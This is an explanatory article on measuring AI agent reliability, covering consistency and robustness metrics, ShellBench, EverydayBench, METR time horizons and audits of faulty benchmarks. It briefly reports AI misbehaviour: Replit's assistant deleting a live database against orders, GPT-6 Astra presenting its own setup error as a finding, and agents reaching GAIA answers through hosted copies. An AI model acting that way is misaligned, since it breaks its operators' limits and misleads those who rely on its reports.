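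Variation between runs can be desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that knows several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to leave out the trajectory metrics where the route doesn't matter. For some agents, leaving them out hardly changes the overall consistency score. GPT-5.2's score on τ-bench, for example, is 0.804 with those metrics and 0.803 without them.

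### Another way to measure consistency

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's behaviour across versions of a task that differ in form but not in meaning. It uses U-statistics to compare the outputs and kernel methods to compare the sequences of actions.

A U-statistic averages a comparison over every set of distinct observations, here every pair of runs. For pass-or-fail results, the simplest comparison is whether the two runs agree. They agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)², the same quantity that Rabanser and colleagues measure. Unlike their formula, the average over distinct pairs has no upward bias, so with five runs the coin-tossing agent would score 0 on average instead of 0.2. On their dashboard, the Princeton researchers defend their formula as a description of the runs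 observed rather than an estimate for a wider population. A shop deciding whether to rely on an agent needs the estimate, because it will depend on future runs.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are, in this case two sequences of actions. One method that uses kernels, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within each of two groups of runs with similarity between the groups:

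MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are runs with the original wording, *y* and *y*′ are runs with the new wording, and *k* is the kernel. If rewording has no effect, the three averages cancel, however much the agent varies from run to run. The method can therefore separate a change of strategy from ordinary variation. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectories only across identical runs and record only success or failure after rewording, so they don't make this comparison.

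In experiments on three agent benchmarks, Raj and colleagues found that small variations in a task could make an agent's strategy collapse even when the agent had the knowledge to succeed. Their trajectory metrics were much more sensitive to such changes than the single-run success rate. That sensitivity helps find where an agent goes wrong, but a shop would still need to know which changes of strategy lead to wrong refunds.

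### Faults, changed formats and rewording

To measure robustness, the tester reruns all the tasks under a changed condition and compares the accuracy:

*R* = min(accuracy under the change / original accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its original success rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They calculate this ratio separately for tool faults, changes to the format of data and tools, and reworded instructions.

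The injected faults barely reduced most agents' accuracy. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while the other kept only 62%. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but agents would have seen few of these faults. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. An agent making ten calls would have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a fault.

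Nine in ten of the injected faults were also errors that are easy to recognise, such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies, which would reach the agent about once in 500 calls. These deserve more attention than they got, because a refund agent that gets an empty reply from an order lookup, for example, may conclude that the customer never bought anything.

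The format changes were of medium strength. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the software wrapped each reply in an extra layer. Agents kept at least 91% of their accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other changes that agents meet in use, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

Rewording had more effect. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, meaning it lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer-service request leads to only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an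 agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different search.

These scores depend on whether the new wording preserves the task. In one example from the paper, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings could lose a detail and make a task harder. The paper describes cleaning up formatting and removing very short versions, but not checking that the meaning stayed the same. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be due to changes in the task rather than to the agents.

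A single ratio also can't show how much disruption an agent tolerates before it fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses repeated runs and tests several levels of rewording and faults, so a tester can look for the point at which performance drops. The design borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest performs.

### Calibration and discrimination

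After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, they grouped tasks by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1.

Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. AUROC measures this as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident in the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier metric combines calibration and discrimination. It equals 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

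The table compares two imaginary agents, each of which gets 70% of refunds right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The perfectly calibrated agent doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. The other agent's percentages are less accurate, but the shop could catch every mistake by having its staff check the low-confidence refunds.

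Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, and Anthropic's Claude models do particularly well. Discrimination has not improved as much. On GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models are worse. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, with a GAIA score of 0.79 for calibration but only 0.57 for discrimination. On τ-bench discrimination is improving, but from a low starting point. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether accuracy rose as they set aside the least confident answers. For most models, accuracy was no higher than if the answers had been set aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures.

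The discrimination scores on τ-bench rest on little data. An agent with 80% accuracy fails only 26 of its 130 runs, and many of those are repeats of the same few tasks. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, also criticizes asking agents about themselves, since the wording of the question can influence the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary customers can't inspect the models' internal probabilities, and that the alternatives need labelled data or a second model. So the scores are a fair measure of what a shop could learn by asking the agent, though a better method might reveal more.

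### Safety

A model grader, again GPT-4o, read the record of each run and looked for violations of set rules. In the airline tasks the rules covered matters such as verifying the customer's identity, charging the correct amount and making no changes that the customer had not requested. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, counting only tasks that had one. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the worst violation determines the figure for each task. The two combine as follows:

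Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 had a compliance of 0.949 and a harm score of 0.375. It therefore broke a rule on about 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625 (1 − 0.375). Its safety score is 1 − 0.051 × 0.625, or 0.968.

Rabanser and colleagues leave this safety score out of their overall average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent in an average, so they recommend treating safety as a separate, strict requirement. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can also hide rare, serious harm. An agent would also score 0.968 if it committed a low-severity violation on one task in eight, or a high-severity violation on one task in 31. A shop could tolerate the low-severity violations much more easily, so it would learn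 more from the number of violations at each severity level than from the score.

The severity values are also open to question. The grader's instructions define 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula relabels those scores as medium and halves their weight. PREreview's reviewer adds that nobody has established how well the grader judges harm, which Rabanser and colleagues accept as a limitation.

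Even so, grading alone can't explain such a large drop in violations. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, had a compliance of 0.359 on the same airline tasks, so it broke a rule on nearly two thirds of them. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation across the models, and serious violations are rare.

### The overall score and its trend

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average of its outcome, trajectory and resource scores, robustness is an average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier metric. The table gives all the scores for two models on the 26 airline tasks. The older model's figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

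| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 |
| Mix of actions | 0.760 | 0.857 |
| Order of actions | 0.613 | 0.754 |
| Resource consistency | 0.783 | 0.811 |
| Faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Changed formats | 0.938 | 0.894 |
| Rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 |
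| Brier | 0.380 | 0.695 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 |
| Harm score | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Accuracy nearly tripled, while outcome consistency barely changed. The newer model appears more sensitive to rewording, but its drop was only two tasks out of 26, and the older model solved too few tasks to drop much.

Rabanser and colleagues found that, across all 15 models, accuracy improved greatly over 24 months of releases but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. GPT-5.5, for example, has an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model.

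The contrast with accuracy is partly due to the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, the lowest-ranked agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the top-ranked agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. The top agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the bottom agent's on accuracy and 58% smaller on reliability. Reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. Among the reasons they might be wrong, Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight-line projection of the trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

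The team and the reviewer agree that equal weights are also a choice. They don't give the dimensions equal influence. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 across the agents, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15, so predictability affects the ranking most. A shop that cared only about robustness would choose the agent that scores 0.99 on it, even though that agent completes only 50.3% of tasks. The separate metrics are more useful than the total for deciding whether an agent suits a job.

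A more basic objection is that capable enough agents will be reliable anyway, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only near perfection, and no agent they tested averaged more than 80%. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. The objection is stronger for a claim as strict as the shop's, though the severity of the remaining failures would still matter.

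In late November 2026, the study's dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, with no model released after May. When the team added the last four models, it found that accuracy had jumped again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In the same update, the team blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including websites that hosted copies of them. It is unknown whether reliability still lags behind accuracy in models released since May.

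### Conditions that nobody varied

This design is useful because it keeps everything the same except the chosen change. If accuracy falls after rewording by more than it varies between repeated runs, the rewording caused the drop. Records of ordinary use rarely support such a firm conclusion.

The conclusion covers only the changes the tester made. Rabanser and colleagues varied wording, formats and faults separately, so their results don't show what happens when a customer writes carelessly while the payment service is failing. They made individual calls fail at random, whereas a real outage can last an hour and make every retry fail. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might retry more, check more or ask a person for help.

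Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several well-known failures. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite being told not to. They suggest that testing how severe the assistant's failures were, and whether it still obeyed the prohibition when it was reworded, would have revealed the danger. But they matched metrics to incidents after it was known what had gone wrong. To find the problem in advance, a tester would have had to give the assistant a database it could delete and a reason to touch it.

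Soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, users found that in long conversations it invented facts and became hostile, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The experiments stopped each GAIA task after ten minutes and each τ-bench task after five, too soon to reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations.

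## Tests built from samples of real work

The airline tasks and research questions that Rabanser and colleagues used did not come from a record of what airlines or researchers need done, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would succeed in either job. To estimate that, a tester needs a sample of the work itself.

### Population, selection and weights

The shop with the refund agent could define its population of work as every refund request it received last year. If it tested the agent on a random sample of those requests, the agent's success rate on the sample would estimate its success rate on the whole year's requests.

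Random selection works poorly for rare kinds of request. If 2% of orders are paid for with gift cards, a random sample of 900 orders would include only about 18 gift-card orders. To deal with this, survey researchers draw a fixed number from each kind and then weight the results by how common each kind is. The figures in the table are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Number tested | Success rate |
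|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 90% | 300 | 99% |
| Goods damaged in transit | 8% | 300 | 97% |
| Gift-card orders | 2% | 300 | 40% |

The weighted average is 97.7%, while the plain average of the three rates is 78.7%. The weighted average is the right estimate of how often the agent will succeed overall, but the shop also needs the separate rates, which show that most gift-card customers will get the wrong result.

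A company selling a general-purpose agent has no such list of requests, so whoever tests the agent has to decide which tasks represent its work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing domains by their share of the economy or from a government list of occupations. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is sensible for an investor following the technology, but a housing office would learn little from the results.

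### Samples from occupations and freelance projects

For its GDPval test, OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for GPT-5.2, which several generations of models have since replaced.

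This method covers many kinds of work, but a win rate is hard to turn into a failure rate, because work that loses a comparison may be unusable or only slightly worse, and work that wins may still contain a serious mistake. Each task also comes as a complete written brief, so the method doesn't test whether a system can find out what the client wants, which is part of many jobs.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects fall into 23 categories, including animation and architecture. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Poor-quality work accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete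 work for 35.7%. These scores are also out of date, since they predate every model in the newer tests below.

In the autumn of 2025, the best model came close to parity with professionals on one sample of paid work, while the best agent failed almost every project in the other, which was drawn from freelance work. The freelance projects were often longer and needed more specialised software, and evaluators judged the agent's work by the standard of a paying client. Reports of a score for "real work" should therefore state what work was sampled and who would have had to accept it.

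### Samples from logs of use: ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) bases its 100 tasks on 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains one of the harnesses tested, leads the project. Software grouped similar requests, and the researchers used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to review 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups. The model classed 233 groups as coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each. Developers built tasks from these scenarios, and reviewers accepted or rejected each task.

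The tasks are modelled on real requests, but the developers invented the details. A model grades 90 of the tasks, and code grades the other ten. A typical request is 43 words long, and the agent receives it with a cluttered workspace. In the model-graded tasks, the workspace holds a median of 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, receipts and chat logs. Some records are out of date or contradict each other, and some of the emails are phishing attempts. These 90 tasks have 721 grading criteria, of which 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety, meaning that the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

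The first version, in November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December revision covers 19 models, five harnesses and three reasoning-effort settings. With three attempts at each combination, and one model left out of one harness, the total is 84,600. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. The lowest model average is 18.8%.

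The repeated attempts also show how the failures are distributed. The middle row of the table shows results calculated for a hypothetical agent whose chance of success on every task equals GPT-6 Astra's average.

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Same average, equal chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| All models and harnesses | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

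GPT-6 Astra is more like the split agent described earlier than the steady one. About two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times. Another attempt at those tasks would seldom succeed.

With this much variation between tasks, the scores have a margin of error of up to about 7.5 points when used to estimate performance on similar requests. The three leading models are within 1.1 points of each other, so they are effectively tied.

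One task shows how much the pass rate can depend on the definition of success. The user wants a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open that evening, but an email mentions that it is booked for a private event. The user also wants a note naming the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87%. The file names matter to a user who intends to check the agent's work, but hardly matter to one who only wants a restaurant recommendation. Of the 100 tasks, 77 have a criterion of this kind.

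Omissions like these were also common in the November results. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that 51% of failures involved leaving information out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. Koc and colleagues are more cautious in the December paper, noting that the grades for the restaurant task don't show which records an agent read or why it left one out.

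Of all attempts, 17.1% failed at least one safety criterion. Among the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% (4,560) still failed on safety, and a user who looked only at the result would have accepted them. However, Koc and colleagues did not rate the severity of these failures, and an agent can fail some criteria just by not mentioning something. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts proposed a plan that failed to account for a school pickup, which is a serious oversight but less harmful than actually leaving a child at school. When people rechecked 17 of the safety failures the grader reported, they upheld only ten, so the true rate may be lower.

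ShellBench adds to the evidence on how much the harness affects scores. The best and worst models were 47.9 points apart in a typical harness, while the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart for a typical model. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Koc and colleagues warn that picking the five models by their scores narrows the gap between them.

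GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% score doesn't measure the share of everyday requests it completes, because the researchers took only the largest groups of requests and gave every task the same weight, however common its group was. Reviewers also watched two models attempt the tasks and considered difficulty when deciding which to accept, so the mix of easy and hard tasks reflects their decisions as well as the logs. The logs contain only requests that people thought worth making, so they underrepresent tasks, such as tax returns, that users stop giving an assistant once they learn it can't handle them.

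### Fixed criteria, open answers: EverydayBench

A ShellBench workspace stays the same between attempts, but much everyday work depends on websites, where prices and opening hours change and several answers may be acceptable. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the live web by setting the criteria for success in advance without prescribing a particular answer.

One of the 77 tasks is to find a studio to rent. The agent may recommend between one and three properties, and different choices can be equally good. Code recalculates the monthly cost and the money due on moving in, and checks both against the user's limits. To check the rent and availability date, software retrieves the listing the agent cited, and a model judges whether the page supports the agent's claim. A model then grades each part of the work from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, taking the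 earlier checks into account. An attempt passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task, including needs that a user would have but might not state. In one task, the user is thinking of buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to let to holidaymakers, and wants a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property would have to be legally eligible but didn't check whether local rules allow holiday lets. A grader working from the literal request might have passed that answer. The drawback is that the score depends partly on the graders' criteria for what a user needs but hasn't stated, which are a matter of judgment.

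Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code, tied for the highest pass rate, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and effort, 32.3% of runs passed. Among high-scoring agents, the most common fault in research was making claims that the cited page did not fully support. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a range of referral rewards to grow a bookshop's newsletter, but its source supported only a public thank-you.

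Huang and colleagues also regraded the same finished work later, against the current web. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. When they reran three agents a month apart and graded the new work promptly, scores did not systematically fall. The earlier drop therefore came from answers going out of date, not from agents getting worse. Scores from tests on the live web should be reported with the test date, and nobody can repeat such a test under exactly the same conditions.

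Results by type of work are the most useful part of a broad test, but usually the least certain. They can show differences that an average hides. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 43% of tasks overall, but 69% of those that involved building something for the user and only 18% of those that involved analysis. The analysis figure comes from passing two tasks out of 11, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

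Two features of the test's design limit how well it can support a claim that an agent is trustworthy. Huang and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves instead of sampling them from a population, so the pass rate applies directly to those 77 tasks and only by analogy to others. They also excluded attempts interrupted by a timeout or a crash and repeated them until one finished. That is fair for comparing models, but the pass rate then leaves out interruptions that could stop an agent from completing a customer's task, such as finding a flat.

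### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, organises its results by task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent works. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the procedure. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation for the original version:

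log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and *β* measures how much its chances fall each time the task's length doubles. Setting *p* to 0.5 makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. For the 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

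Progress has been remarkably fast, but an agent succeeds only half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is far from what a business would call reliable. The table shows the task lengths the equation gives for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, using an illustrative value of 0.6 for *β*.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
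| 99% | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 33 seconds |

The bottom rows extrapolate the curve well beyond its reliable range, because short tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as ambiguous instructions. But they show how an agent can finish a three-day programming job in half its attempts and still be unfit to issue refunds unsupervised.

### Disputes about time horizons

Time horizons attract more scrutiny than most benchmark scores because of what people infer from them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That inference holds only if METR's tasks resemble knowledge work, and critics doubt that they do.

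METR has rated its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness". According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. METR also acknowledges that its tasks differ systematically from real work, because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. ShellBench's restaurant task includes a stale listing and a contradictory email, the kind of difficulty that METR's older tasks mostly lack.

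The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. The people METR timed also earned bonuses for speed, which pushes their times down. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend could still be biased if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks.

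Another objection is that some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the plotted horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so none can show whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

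Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons based on METR's work with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. It is believable that they are longer, because METR's tasks are tidy. The size of the gap is doubtful, because Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on a separate capability index instead of using METR's measurements. Staff may also give agents impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses.

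METR has responded by changing the test. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Extending the suite is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

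The level of METR's time horizon matters more to a shop than its trend, but the level is less well supported. METR's tasks are not a sample from a defined body of work, so a time horizon can't be converted into a success rate for any particular job. It is more useful for deciding which jobs to test next.

### Work that is hard to score

Tasks that software can check are easy to use in tests. They are also easy to use in training, because developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure the kinds of work that models have practiced most. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

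METR's November update included hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Still, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

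Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if its work met every item.

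The missing 35% could be serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or a sense of Epoch's style.

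In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

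This is some of the most realistic evidence available, because the graders know the work and would have to work with the results. But the sample is small and comes from one unusual employer. Epoch also removes tasks from the test once a model can do them, which keeps scores low. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The November result therefore shows that models had not mastered any of the tasks still in the test, but it can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

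### Work that the samples leave out

A sample supports claims about the population the tester drew it from, at the time of the draw. A shop is better placed than most benchmark designers to build such a test, because it has last year's refund requests and knows what its staff decided in each case. It can draw its own sample, weight it correctly and report gift-card orders separately. Public tests can help it choose two or three candidate systems for that trial.

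Work that involves physical equipment is missing from nearly all the public samples. OpenAI chose mostly digital occupations for GDPval, and agents in ShellBench act only through a computer's command line, software tools and connections to other programs. The results therefore can't be extended to an agent that directs a warehouse robot or schedules repairs on machines it can't see.

These tests also rarely include long-running duties. The average run in EverydayBench lasted between 2 and 13 minutes, depending on the agent. METR's longest tasks would take a person days, but each is a single assignment with an end. An agent that looks after a mailbox for six months has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, notice when a rule has changed and remember promises it made months earlier. Testing this would require running the agent for six months or convincingly simulating that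 period.

None of these tests breaks down its main results by the language of the request, and GDPval draws its occupations from the American economy. If one in ten of the shop's customers writes in Polish, the shop should test a separate sample of Polish requests, because a system with no failures in English could still fail in Polish.

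## Audits of the tests and their grading

A test built from the shop's past refund requests uses the staff's decisions as its answer key, so if the staff wrongly refused some claims, the test will fail an agent for paying them. Published tests have similar faults, and researchers have measured how much those faults change the scores on several of them.

### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of known errors. If those errors caused correct outcomes on all 24 tasks to count as failures, a perfect agent would score 52% on all 50 tasks. If it truthfully reported 100% confidence every time, its calibration score would also be 0.52, because its confidence would exceed its recorded accuracy by 48 points.

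The real errors had a similar effect, though not all of them were of this kind. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same team reports that predictability scores rose for almost every agent once they removed the faulty tasks. They warn that benchmark errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

Errors in a test affect pass^5 especially strongly, because one spoiled run in five is enough to fail a task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined agents' logs, the full records of what each agent received, did and produced. They found that errors, some made by the simulated customers, and ambiguities had caused the pass^5 of leading agents on τ-bench's airline tasks to be understated by nearly 50%.

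SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks, was meant to be free of such problems. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

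In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test calls a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

OpenAI picked these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement. An agent also tends to fail a task with a broken test on every run, which makes its failures look more consistent than they are.

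### Checks that accept wrong work

τ-bench has errors in the other direction too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks. Some tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is an unchanged booking. An agent that does nothing leaves every booking unchanged. A working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

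Zhu and colleagues used cases like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which centers on task validity and outcome validity. A test has task validity when an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when passing the check means that the agent did the task. The do-nothing agent's success violates task validity, because the agent passes without being able to read the ticket rules. Software tests that accept a faulty repair violate outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in how results were reported in all ten.

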